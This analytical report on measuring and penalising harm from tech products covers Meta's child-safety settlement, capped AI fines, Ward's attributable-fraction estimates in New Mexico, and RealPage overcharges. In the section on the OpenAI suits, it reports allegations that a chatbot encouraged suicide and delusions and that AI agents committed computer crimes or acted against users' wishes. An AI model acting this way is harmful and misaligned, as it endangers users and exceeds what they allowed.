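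Meta also argued that a penalty "wholly disproportionate" to the offence violates the constitutional right to due process. The Supreme Court applied such a test in 1919, after a railway had overcharged two sisters by 66 cents each. It upheld penalties of $75 to each sister, more than a hundred times the loss, reasoning that a legislature may fit a penalty to the public wrong instead of the private injury. That ruling supports the fourth view, though it involved only two passengers. In 2022 the federal appeals court that covers California reviewed a $925 million award for about 1.85 million unlawful robocalls, at $500 each. It held that a total can be unconstitutional even if the amount for each call is lawful, and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider how serious the violations were.

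State law requires similar judgements. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, but the court must consider the seriousness and duration of the misconduct and the defendant's wealth. The maximum therefore did not predict what Meta would pay. In *Meta heads to child safety trial facing financial damages* (Ortutay, 2026), law professor James Grimmelmann pointed to the AI company Anthropic, which faced claims of up to $150,000 for each book it had copied and paid about $3,000 per book. That case settled, however, so the amount shows what the parties were willing to accept and is weak evidence of what a judge would have ordered.

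Eleven days after Meta's filing, the states told the judge they were unlikely to seek the $1.4 trillion. By August their lawyers were talking about roughly $200 billion. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Ruwitch (2026, *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off*) that the states had no specific amount in mind and accused Meta of publicising the highest number to make them look unreasonable. Asked what the right figure was, he mentioned the company's annual revenue of $200 billion and added, "Maybe more. Maybe less." A penalty chosen this way is based on what the company can pay and has little to do with the number of violations.

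### What Meta agreed to pay

The trial opened on 18 August 2026 and ended in a settlement eight days later, before any verdict. Meta denied wrongdoing. News reports put the settlement at $17 billion or $18 billion, but much of that amount depends on what other companies do.

PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, added up the payment schedules. Meta must pay the states $11.66 billion in ten yearly instalments, $75 million for their costs, and $459 million to settle separate claims that it had shared users' data with third parties. These guaranteed payments total $12.19 billion. Another $5.02 billion is conditional, so Meta could pay the states up to $17.21 billion. Texas has its own agreement for up to about $1 billion, which brings the maximum to roughly $18 billion.

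Meta owes the conditional part only if, within ten years, Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent limits on teenagers' use and those with annual profits above $10 billion also owe the states matching sums. The condition may help the states win similar terms from Meta's rivals, but almost 30% of the maximum payment therefore does not depend on how Meta behaved or whom it hurt.

The guaranteed sum averages about $1.2 billion a year, which is about 2% of Meta's 2025 profit of $60.46 billion (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Meta's $17 billion child-safety settlement is the biggest tech payout ever*). That may be too little to deter a company of this size, although the settlement also restricts its products. Teenagers face a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can relax these limits. The headline figure will leave out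 most of the advertising revenue Meta loses because of them.

The $12.19 billion is not an estimate of harm, or even a price per violation. The states described the case as law enforcement and told the court that they were not seeking damages (Top Class Actions (2025) quotes their brief). Yet for tax purposes they must now report at least half of the money as restitution and remediation, which companies can generally deduct, unlike fines. The case ended before anyone made a finding of loss that could support that label. Comparing the settlement with the $200 billion also doesn't show what discount Meta received, because the larger figure covered the claims at trial, while the settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories.

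This approach also doesn't compensate the people who may have been hurt. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* notes that claims by individuals and schools survive. Those plaintiffs still have to prove causation and loss, which the states could avoid.

Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, reports the criticisms that Meta paid too little for a company of its value and that the states used the lawsuit to obtain rules that would have been unconstitutional if a legislature had passed them. The second criticism is a serious worry when penalties multiply without limit, because a company facing a theoretical bill that would bankrupt it may agree to almost any terms, including ones the state could not have won at trial. But Meta had strong lawyers and had already seen the states abandon the $1.4 trillion figure,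 so it is hard to know how much it influenced the deal.

### The deception suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits against OpenAI, each in its own courts. The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, including to parents. The complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged suicide and delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, and AI agents that committed computer crimes or acted against their users' wishes. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

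A private plaintiff who blames ChatGPT for a suicide has to show that the person would probably have lived without it. A state that pleads deception has an easier task, as the Meta litigation showed. In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the four states' case before trial. In the *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she rejected Meta's argument that the states needed consumer surveys to prove that its statements had misled anyone. She reasoned that a denial that the apps are addictive is misleading on its face if Meta designed them to be addictive. She also rejected the argument that the statements could be false only if social media addiction was a recognised diagnosis.

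The states suing OpenAI will still have to identify particular statements, show that they were false or likely to mislead, and connect them with the company's trade. Some may also have to prove that OpenAI knew the truth. Meta's list of states with this requirement included Kansas but not Nebraska. OpenAI may argue that a phrase such as "trustworthy and reliable" is puffery, ordinary sales talk that the law does not punish. Meta made the same argument about 62 statements. The judge left that question for trial, and her rulings do not bind the eight state courts.

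The states cannot ignore harm completely, since they can hardly prove a safety claim false without showing that the product was dangerous. But they can show this with test results, internal warnings and a few documented incidents, without an attributable fraction or a list of victims. Deception is therefore one of the few existing legal claims that could cover case C. A company that tells the public its system cannot cause a disaster, while its own engineers put the chance at 0.1% a year, has misled people even if nothing ever goes wrong. It is much harder to bring a deception claim against a company that says nothing about the risk.

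If the states win, they will face the same problem of counting violations that arose in New Mexico. OpenAI could argue for one violation per statement, and the states could argue for one per user. In a populous state, the two totals could differ by a factor of many thousands.

### Fines with a ceiling

Recent AI laws avoid trillion-dollar totals by capping penalties. The EU's AI Act sets the cap at a fixed sum or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to developers of the most powerful models and set the cap at a fixed sum. The table gives the caps for two imaginary large companies, with turnovers of 1 billion and 200 billion, in euros or dollars as appropriate.

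| Breach | Rule | Turnover of 1 billion | Turnover of 200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, banned practice | €35 million or 7% | €70 million | €14 billion |
| AI Act, most other duties | €15 million or 3% | €30 million | €6 billion |
| AI Act, misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €10 million | €2 billion |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $1 million |
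| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million |

Tying fines to a percentage of turnover keeps them large enough for a big company to notice, which a fixed sum cannot do. But turnover is a poor measure of danger. A small company with a reckless product faces a lower maximum fine than a large company that has made a minor mistake.

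The AI Act lists what authorities should consider when they set a fine below the ceiling, including how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate, what the company gained, and, where appropriate, how many people were affected and how much damage they suffered. SB 53 also makes the amount depend on the severity of the violation. So an enforcer who has proved a breach without measuring harm may still have to estimate the harm to justify the fine. This estimate can be much rougher than one needed for a damages award, because it only has to place the case within a range.

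Case C shows that a fixed cap on fines can do little to deter a company from running a large risk. The system's expected harm is $5 million a year, and a redesign costing $1 million a year would halve it. Suppose a law required the redesign, with a maximum fine of $1 million and a one in five chance of detection each year. If the company ignored the law, it would expect to pay $200,000 a year in fines and so save $800,000. With a maximum of €30 million and the same chance of detection, it would expect to pay up to €6 million and would have good reason to comply. If the disaster happened, a $1 million fine would equal 0.02% of the $5 billion loss. SB 53 counts damage of more than $1 billion from one incident as catastrophic, so its $1 million maximum for a single violation is a thousandth of the smallest such loss.

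Defenders of these caps reply that the comparison is unfair, because the fines were never meant to pay for disasters. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. Publishing a plan costs far less than $1 million, so even a modest fine gives a company reason to do it. Injured people can still sue for their losses, and the caps do not limit what they recover.

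This answer is good for routine paperwork but weaker for the duty to report an incident, because a company that conceals one may avoid far more than $1 million in lawsuits and lost customers. New York's legislature passed maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, which would have made concealment less attractive, before the governor negotiated them down. The answer also relies on compensation to deter the disaster itself, but the company in case C could pay at most a tenth of the loss, and a $1 million fine would do almost nothing to make up the difference.

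## Can statistics isolate the share of harm one system caused?

A state that wants a company to pay for repairs has to tie the amount to harm the company caused. New Mexico tried to do this with Meta in May 2026, six weeks after a jury ordered the company to pay the state $375 million in penalties. The state's main witness on the numbers, Zachary Ward, who teaches health decision sciences at Harvard, testified that statistics could isolate social media's share of the blame for teenagers' mental health problems (Salvatore, 2026, *Social Media Harm To Teens Can Be Pinpointed, Judge Told*). The judge believed him, but his figures covered all social media, and the case was only against Meta.

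### The population attributable fraction

The attributable fraction in case B described only people who used the system. A state that runs services for everyone needs the system's share of all cases, among users and non-users together. Epidemiologists call this the population attributable fraction:

population attributable fraction = *p*(RR − 1) / (1 + *p*(RR − 1))

Here *p* is the share of the population exposed and RR is the relative risk. Suppose 60% of 100,000 teenagers use an app heavily, and 15% of the heavy users are depressed, compared with 10% of the others. The relative risk is 1.5. Of the 13,000 depressed teenagers, 9,000 are heavy users and 4,000 are not. If everyone had the lower rate, there would be 10,000 cases, so the app accounts for 3,000 of the 13,000, or 23%. The formula gives the same answer, since 0.6 × 0.5 is 0.3, and 0.3/1.3 is 23%.

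That figure is causal only if the heavy users would have had the 10% rate without the app. If they tend to come from unhappier homes, 12% of them might have been depressed anyway. This is called confounding, and here it would reduce the app's share to 1,800 cases, or 14%. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, but putting the adjusted relative risk (15/12, or 1.25) into the formula gives 13%, because the formula is exact only when both groups have the same background rate. Multiplying the attributable fraction among heavy users by their share of all cases gives the correct 14%.

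Depression may also lead to heavy use. If about 1,400 of these teenagers began using the app heavily because they were already depressed, that would account for the whole difference between the groups, even if the app caused no depression. Had those 1,400 remained light users, both groups would have a rate of 13%.

Researchers often have poor measurements of exposure as well. In surveys, teenagers guess how much they use social media. Random errors in their guesses usually make the two groups look more alike, so the fraction comes out too small, but it comes out too large if depressed teenagers overestimate their use more than others do. Company records can also be inaccurate. Meta's data showed 195,453 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and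 Decree* (2026). That is well above the estimate of about 150,000 teenagers in the state, presumably because some teenagers have several accounts and some users lie about their age.

### Ward's estimates for New Mexico

Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second phase of the case without a jury and issued his judgment on 6 August 2026. He had kept most evidence of statewide harm out of the first phase to avoid confusing the jurors, so he first heard it in full in the second phase.

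Ward analysed the state's 2023 Youth Risk and Resiliency Survey, which asks students about their health and behaviour. He adjusted for the confounding factors that the survey recorded and also drew on medical research, favouring studies with strong designs. He concluded that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that would not have existed without social media. These children made up 21% of those with any mental health concern.

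| Problem | Share that would not exist without social media |
|---|---|
| Symptoms of depression | 26% |
| Symptoms of anxiety | 20% |
| Less than eight hours' sleep | 15% |
| At least one risk factor for suicide | 22% |
| Disordered eating, middle school students | 40% |

KANW's *New Mexico Department of Justice rests case in second phase* (2026) reported that he put the share at 45% for girls with disordered eating. Every figure is below 50%, so under the rule that requires a relative risk above 2, no child could have won a lawsuit on these numbers alone. The state did not have to meet that rule because it was suing over a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community, and had to show only that Meta was a substantial cause.

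"One in ten" and "21%" are consistent if about half of the children in this age range have a mental health concern. "Mental health concern" must therefore cover much more than diagnosed illness, which matters when someone multiplies the number of children by the cost of treatment.

Biedscheid cited other figures for 2023 showing that high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 17% more likely to have symptoms of anxiety than those who used it less. Even if every student used it that often, a relative risk of 1.17 would give a population attributable fraction of only 14.5%. Ward's figure for anxiety was 20%. He included younger students and consulted other research, which may explain some of the gap. But he was also estimating what would happen without any social media, so he counted occasional users as exposed too. A world without social media differs from the real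 one in many ways besides the absence of Meta's alleged wrong, which was to design its apps to hold teenagers' attention and to mislead people about the risks.

### McCrary's objection

Justin McCrary, an economist who teaches law at Columbia, disputed Ward's findings for Meta, mainly on the grounds that they were correlations and did not establish causes (Dinzeo and Swift, 2026, *Meta expert disputes New Mexico testimony on social media mental health causation*). A day earlier, a statistics expert for Meta had said that the state's key witness ignored other explanations, such as wider access to mental health care (Salvatore, 2026, *Social Media Not Proven To Harm Mental Health, Judge Told*).

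Wider access to care is a poor explanation for a difference between heavy and light users who answered the same survey in the same year, though it could explain why doctors diagnose more depression than they did ten years ago. McCrary's criticism is harder to dismiss because a single survey cannot show whether the depression or the heavy use came first, and Ward could adjust only for what the survey had recorded.

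Biedscheid rejected McCrary's testimony in one sentence, writing that McCrary's presentation of the data was incomplete and did not undermine Ward's "more thorough analysis". He did not say what was missing. He explained at greater length that other evidence supported the same conclusion. The psychologist Jean Twenge had testified that most studies following teenagers over time found that social media use led to depression, and that people in experiments became less lonely and depressed when they used it less. Three other Meta experts said that research had not definitively shown that social media causes harm. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to consider the evidence as a whole.

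This is a reasonable way to decide whether social media does harm, but it gives much less support for a particular number. If people in an experiment feel better after cutting down, that is evidence that the fraction is above zero, but it is as consistent with 5% as with 21%.

Biedscheid found Meta liable without relying on Ward's percentages. He wrote that even without them, more anxiety, depression and lost sleep would be a "highly probable result" of how Meta designed its apps. An appeal court could therefore reject Ward's percentages and still uphold the finding of nuisance.

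In July, a federal judge tentatively barred McCrary from testifying about causation in the other states' case against Meta, according to MLex's *Meta loses bid to block US states' damages expert* (2026). The ruling concerns his expertise, and his objection would be just as strong if a psychiatrist had made it.

The wider scientific dispute remains unresolved. Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue in *Social media is harming adolescents* that the harm is large enough to change mental health across whole populations. A National Academies report that Meta submitted as evidence lists other proposed explanations for the recent decline in mental health, including gun violence, climate change, poverty and isolation.

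### From all social media to one company

Twenge testified that Meta's platforms in particular were a substantial contributing factor, but Biedscheid cited no percentage for Meta alone. He did not need one to decide liability, because he followed a California ruling against lead paint makers, which held that a company that helped create a nuisance is liable even if others contributed.

The evidence on Meta's share was mixed. In a 2024 survey, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily, 57% used TikTok, 50% used Instagram and 20% used Facebook. If each daily user of each app counts equally, Meta's two apps, Instagram and Facebook, account for 35% of the use among these four. That leaves out Snapchat, which a state official described as the main platform for sextortion (threatening to publish someone's intimate pictures). But teachers and education officials said Instagram caused more trouble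 in schools than any other app. Biedscheid accepted this and reasoned that harmful use mattered more than total use.

A but-for test would instead estimate how many fewer children would be unwell if Meta had behaved lawfully and its rivals had stayed the same. Many teenagers might have spent the time on TikTok. Biedscheid recognised this when he refused to order strict age checks, which he expected to push users to other platforms.

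Suppose that 21 cases in every 100 would disappear if there were no social media. If only Meta's apps disappeared, perhaps only five would, because rival apps would have harmed the other 16 children anyway. Every rival could make the same argument, and the companies together would then pay for far fewer than 21 cases. The separate shares could also add up to more than 21, because two apps may both be but-for causes of the same injury, as when a predator finds a child on Instagram and blackmails him on Snapchat.

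Market shares add up to 100%, which makes them convenient for dividing damages among companies. The California Supreme Court did this in *Sindell*, where every company had made the same drug. AI apps differ from one another, so a company's share of use may be well above or below its share of the harm.

### From $3.7 billion to $567 million

New Mexico's plan, from child welfare policy expert Dana Weiner, covered awareness campaigns, screening, referrals and treatment over 15 years. The state's economist estimated that it would cost $3.7 billion, including more than $2.8 billion to treat mental health problems in people aged 11 to 17. Under cross-examination, the economist said she had not tried to work out how much of the total was unrelated to social media, according to Novak Jones, who covered the trial for Reuters.

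An economics expert for Meta called the abatement plan "a spending plan" and said $27 million would be enough (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Expert Says $27M Is Better Number For Abatement*). The plan cost 137 times as much. In its closing papers, the state asked for $953 million as what it called Meta's "equitable share" of the cost (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG seeks nearly $1 billion payment from Meta*). That is about 26% of the plan's full cost.

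Meta compared itself to a factory that pollutes the air. It argued that a court could order the owner to stop the emissions and cure the existing harm, but could not close the factory or make the owner treat illnesses that the smoke had not caused. Biedscheid adopted the analogy. He started from the state's 15-year cost estimate and reduced the period to five years, because a longer plan would pay for harm that did not yet exist. He refused to fund new hospitals or clinics. He also cut the amount because other platforms shared responsibility, although Meta had not proposed a way to divide it. The final amount was $567 million.

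| Use of the fund | Amount |
|---|---|
| Awareness and prevention | $33 million |
| Screening and assessment | $90 million |
| Referral and coordination | $15 million |
| Treatment | $420 million |
| Running and evaluating the programme | $9 million |

Biedscheid wrote that he had reduced most of these items for Meta's "market share", but gave neither the share nor a formula. The total is 15% of the $3.7 billion plan, but the share this implies for Meta depends on how much of the plan's cost falls in the first five years.

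| Share of the 15-year cost falling in the first five years | Meta's implied share |
|---|---|
| One third (even spending) | 46% |
| One half | 31% |
| 60% | 26% |

Excluding the cost of new buildings would raise these shares. Neither a reader nor an appeal court could tell whether Biedscheid thought Meta was responsible for a quarter of the problem or half of it.

He also listed no reduction for children who would have been unwell without social media, whom Ward estimated to be 79% of those with a mental health concern. Applying the remaining 21% to an even five-year share of the plan would leave $259 million, and applying the 35% share of daily use to that would leave about $91 million. This rough figure, which relies on the state's own expert, is less than a sixth of what Biedscheid ordered.

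There are good reasons not to apply the fraction mechanically. A school has to screen every student to find the ones who need help, and a clinic cannot turn away the four in five whose problems have other causes, because nobody knows which ones they are. Ward's 21% also includes only concerns that would not otherwise exist, so it leaves out children whose existing depression became worse. The fund is also meant to help victims of sexual exploitation.

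Biedscheid relied on a different argument, the "eggshell plaintiff" rule, under which someone who injures an unusually fragile person must pay for all the damage. He reasoned that New Mexico's children face more hardship than most and that Meta had to take them as it found them. The rule fits a vulnerable child whom Instagram made ill, but not one who would have been just as ill without it. Treating that second child looks very much like treating an illness that the factory's smoke had not caused.

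He found no earlier New Mexico case of a court ordering such a fund, and relied on the lead paint ruling and a 2025 federal decision about West Virginia law. The five-year period began with the order, but any appeal will pause it if Meta posts a bond to guarantee payment.

### What chatbot figures can show

Statistics about chatbots are at an earlier stage. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week.

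The number is a prevalence, a measure of how many people in distress were talking to ChatGPT. It is useful for deciding how much care OpenAI should take with the chatbot's answers, but without a comparison group it is not evidence of how many people the chatbot harmed. If similar people who did not use ChatGPT had suicidal plans at a rate of 0.12%, the attributable fraction would be 20%, or 240,000 people a week. If their rate were 0.15%, the fraction would be zero, and if it were 0.2%, the chatbot would be preventing more distress than it causes. Many people probably open the conversation because they are already suicidal, so reverse causation is an even greater problem here than with social media.

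Randomised trials avoid this problem, but so far they have measured milder outcomes. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, but this is a correlation, like Ward's, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use. Every participant used a chatbot, so the researchers could compare versions but could not estimate the effect of using ChatGPT rather than no chatbot.

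*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) compared adults who had access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, with others on a waiting list. All had symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. After four weeks, the Therabot users' symptoms had improved more. Clinicians had designed Therabot and staff monitored its conversations, so the result doesn't show that a general-purpose chatbot that encourages a delusion is harmless. It does show that a chatbot can be beneficial, so the share of harm attributable to one may not be positive.

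Suicide is too rare for a trial of 1,000 people to show whether a chatbot raises the risk. If 1 in 10,000 people would otherwise die by suicide in a year, a year-long trial of that size would most likely record no deaths, even if the chatbot doubled the risk. Researchers would need records covering millions of users, which only the companies and public health agencies hold.

### Testing harm reports for over-represented groups

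Regulators may have only complaints to work with. A person whose loan application an algorithm rejected can report the rejection, but cannot see whether the algorithm rejects similar people more often. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for finding groups that are overrepresented in such reports.

The regulator first needs to know what share of the system's users belongs to each group. As reports arrive, it compares that with the group's share of the reports. If teenagers are 10% of a chatbot's users and 20% of the people who report harm, they are over-represented by a factor of two. This could mean that they suffer more harm, or only that they or their parents are more likely to complain.

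Dai and colleagues deal with this by putting a limit on the difference in reporting. If a group is over-represented by at least a factor *β*, and its ratio of reports to actual harms is at most *b* times the average, then

relative risk for the group ≥ *β* / *b*

If teenagers file at most 1.5 times as many reports per harm as the average user, their relative risk is at least 2/1.5, or 1.33. If they might file twice as many, the lower limit is 1, and the reports do not show that teenagers face above-average risk. The data do not supply this reporting ratio, *b*, so someone has to estimate it separately or defend an assumption about it. Publicity, such as news of a lawsuit about teenagers, can change it quickly.

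A regulator also wants to check the reports as they come in. With an ordinary statistical test, each extra check is another chance of a false alarm. Checking many groups also raises that chance. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied to 20 unrelated groups that have suffered no unusual harm, will wrongly flag at least one 64% of the time. Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, and correct for the number of groups. On data about vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, their method found groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data that researchers had originally needed.

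This relative risk compares one group of users with the average user, so everyone in the comparison was exposed. If a chatbot harmed every group equally, the test would flag none of them. If teenagers already had more suicidal thoughts than adults before chatbots existed, the test might flag teenagers even if the chatbot had caused no harm. The test best suits discrimination claims, where the difference between groups is itself the wrong. For other harms, a regulator can use it to decide where to investigate.

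To turn reports into a rate, the regulator also needs to know how many people used the system and for how long. Company logs are the best source, surveys are rougher, and download counts give little more than an upper limit. The regulator can still publish a range if it states how reliable each number is. With 40 confirmed injuries and between two and four million users, the confirmed rate is 10 to 20 injuries per million users, and the true rate is probably higher because many injuries go unreported.

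### Driverless cars and harm prevented

Driverless cars offer a much better baseline than social media or chatbots. The operator records every mile, crashes are easy to detect, and insurers have decades of data on human drivers. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) compared insurance claims against Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, with claims against ordinary drivers. Waymo's cars had two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, while human drivers would be expected to have 26 over the same distance.

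Some of the researchers worked for Waymo and others for the insurer Swiss Re. The count of two is also so small that the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 72% to 99%, though even a 72% reduction would mean far fewer injuries.

Few people would accept that Waymo owes the two claimants nothing because its cars prevented more harm than they caused. A surgeon who has saved 24 patients still has to pay for carelessly injuring another. Crediting a company for every injury it prevents would also let one with an excellent record save money by neglecting repairs until it had used up the credit.

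The choice of counterfactual resolves most of this. A regulator deciding whether to allow driverless cars should compare them with the human drivers they replace, counting all injuries on both sides. A court hearing a negligence claim should compare the car with a version that a careful company would have put on the road. If Waymo wrongly delayed a software update that would have prevented one of the two injuries, the delay caused that injury, regardless of how many others the cars prevented.

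Biedscheid handled benefits similarly. He found that Meta's apps help people keep in touch, support isolated groups and bring customers to small businesses. He considered these benefits when deciding which changes to order, but did not subtract them from the cost of treating children.

### Evidence that would settle the question

To isolate Meta's share of the harm, researchers would need to change teenagers' exposure to Meta's apps while leaving everything else alone. Tech Policy Press' *Bridging the Gap Between Litigation and Science* reports a recommendation that courts draw on randomised trials, simulations and quasi-experiments. In a quasi-experiment, researchers study the effects of a change that somebody else made.

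A trial that pays individual teenagers to give up Instagram would measure the effect of quitting while friends stay. A girl who quits on her own may feel left out, and this could hide a benefit she would have gained if her friends had quit too. A better trial would randomise whole schools and record how much time students moved to other apps.

The spread of Facebook provided one good quasi-experiment, because the site opened to different American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) found that students' mental health worsened after Facebook reached their college. This isolates the effect of one company's product better than anything in Ward's testimony. But Facebook had few competitors then, and for most of that period no algorithm chose what each user saw, so the size of the effect can't be carried over to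 Instagram in 2026.

Meta's national settlement may provide another comparison, because its time limits for teenagers do not apply to adults. Researchers could compare the sleep and mental health of people just under and just over 18, and check whether the gap is larger than before the settlement. The earlier data would matter because many people leave school or home at about that age, which could itself create a gap.

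Such a study would measure the effect of Meta's apps as they compete with TikTok and YouTube, including any time teenagers shift to those rivals. It would need accurate records of use, linked to health data with the users' consent. Biedscheid ordered Meta to keep its research data programmes open and to let university review boards, rather than the company, decide which studies deserve access.

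## Can the but-for world be reconstructed for prices and decisions?

Overcharges should be easier to measure than depression, because landlords record the rents they charge, and a market where nobody broke the law may show what those rents would otherwise have been. Antitrust courts have relied on such comparisons for about eighty years. They now have to apply them in cases about software that recommends rents, and claimants are asking courts for similar estimates about rejected job applications, personal data and AI products that companies may have chosen not to build.

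### How economists estimate an overcharge

The European Commission's *Quantifying Harm in Actions for Damages* (2011) explains the main methods to judges. It was a draft, but Wolters Kluwer's *Actions for damages* describes the changes in the final 2013 guide as minimal.

Comparator-based methods estimate the but-for world from a real market. An economist can compare prices before and after the infringement began, or compare the affected market with a similar one elsewhere. *Difference-in-differences* combines both comparisons, according to *Which economic methods should be used to assess damage?* (2024), a guide for French courts.

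Suppose that landlords in one city start using pricing software unlawfully, while landlords in a similar city do not.

| Average monthly rent | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City with the software | $1,500 | $1,710 | $210 |
| City without it | $1,400 | $1,540 | $140 |

A before-and-after comparison puts the overcharge at $210, but this blames the software for inflation as well. Comparing the two cities afterwards gives $170, which includes the $100 gap that already existed. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

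overcharge = ($1,710 − $1,500) − ($1,540 − $1,400) = $70

This is right only if rents in both cities would otherwise have risen by the same number of dollars. If they would instead have risen by the same percentage, 10%, the first city's rents would have reached $1,650 and the overcharge is $60. Across 100,000 apartments, the choice between these assumptions changes the estimated total overcharge by $12 million a year. Economists can check which assumption fits the years before the software arrived, though the pattern might have changed even without the software.

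A large employer might also have opened in the first city that year. Regression accounts for this by predicting each apartment's rent from local jobs, the building's age, whether the landlord used the software, and other recorded facts. If the new jobs explain $30 of the increase, the estimated overcharge falls to $40. Maier-Rigaud and Sudaric (2019) state that all comparator methods depend on the economist controlling for every other difference between the markets.

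The infringement may also affect the comparison market. When rents rise in one set of buildings, some tenants move to others, and landlords there can charge more too. Subtracting that increase then understates the overcharge.

Where no clean comparison exists, economists can simulate the market. They estimate how readily tenants leave when the rent rises, assume that landlords compete, and calculate the resulting rents. *Guidelines for Quantifying Harm*, from Spain's competition authority (CNMC), also covers cost-based methods, which add a normal profit to the seller's costs. A simulation can describe a market that has never existed, but its results depend heavily on the assumptions.

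### Certainty about the loss, estimates of the amount

American courts accept that none of these methods is exact. In *Story Parchment v. Paterson Parchment Paper* (1931), a company said that three rivals had conspired to drive it out of business. The Supreme Court held that a claimant must prove with reasonable certainty that it suffered damage, but may then prove the amount by "just and reasonable inference".

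In *Bigelow v. RKO* (1946), the US Supreme Court accepted a rough estimate of lost earnings. Film distributors had conspired to keep new films from a Chicago cinema. Its owners calculated a shortfall of about $116,000 by comparing their takings with a rival cinema's, and about $126,000 by comparing them with their own earlier takings. The jury awarded $120,000, and the Court upheld the award because the distributors had created the uncertainty and should not profit from it. European courts similarly do not require claimants to prove damages to the last cent, according to Oxera's *Quantifying antitrust damages* (2010).

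Claimants get this latitude only in proving the amount of a loss. But they often have to use one regression to prove both that a loss occurred and how large it was, so an estimated overcharge of $40 with a margin of error of $50 may fail to prove that anyone overpaid.

The estimate must also measure only the harm covered by the legal claim being tried. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), more than two million cable subscribers near Philadelphia offered four explanations of how Comcast's takeovers had raised prices. The trial judge accepted only one, that the takeovers had discouraged rivals from building competing networks. The subscribers' expert had calculated $875.6 million in damages by imagining a market without any of the four problems, and he could not separate the damages caused by each. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the class action could not go ahead on that model.

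Comcast creates a particular difficulty for AI cases because software used unlawfully often does something lawful as well. If a court finds that landlords broke the law only by coordinating their rents, they do not owe tenants for the software's entire effect on rents.

*Tyson Foods*, the decision that let meat workers prove their hours from a sample, helps tenants more. A tenant suing alone would need the same regression as a class of a million, so there is a good argument that the class may use it. The jury need not accept the estimate in full. In *Tyson Foods*, the workers' experts estimated $6.7 million in unpaid wages, and the jury awarded $2.9 million. But an average overcharge can hide tenants who negotiated a discount and lost nothing, and landlords can point to those tenants to argue against a class action.

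### Two estimates for rent-setting software

In late 2022 and early 2023, tenants sued the rent-software company RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and managers, alleging that landlords had used the software to collude (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) assembled the most detailed evidence in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*. They collected records of which management companies adopted pricing software and when, and matched them with rents and occupancy at about 37,000 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019.

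A difference-in-differences comparison showed that buildings with the software charged less than similar buildings during the 2008–2010 recession and had fewer empty apartments. During the 2014–2016 recovery, they charged more and had more empty apartments. The recession result suggests that the software helped landlords react faster to demand, which is lawful. But in a boom, both faster reactions and coordination raise rents, so this comparison cannot show how much of the increase was unlawful. An expert who presented the whole increase as an overcharge would face the objection that defeated the subscribers in *Comcast*.

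Calder-Wang and Kim then compared neighbourhoods where few buildings used the same software with neighbourhoods where many did. If the software only helps landlords react faster, rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as more landlords adopt it. They found higher rents and lower occupancy where more buildings used it, which fits coordination. However, higher running costs in those neighbourhoods could produce the same pattern.

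To deal with costs, they built a model of how tenants in ten cities choose apartments. They tested whether actual rents were closer to what landlords would charge to maximise their own profits or the joint profits of everyone using the same software. Before RealPage bought LRO in 2017, joint-profit maximisation fitted rents better for both of the main products, RealPage's YieldStar and its rival LRO. The test found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different products, and it was inconclusive about full coordination after the purchase.

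Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination raised rent by $24.90 per apartment per month in 2019. For the 4.2 million apartments they estimate used the software, that is about $105 million a month. Their paper gives the yearly total as $1.5 billion, but twelve times $105 million is $1.26 billion. If all of RealPage's customers had coordinated after the purchase, the extra rent would have been $53.10 per apartment per month. They used this higher figure as the headline in slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference, with a disclaimer that their work was "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing".

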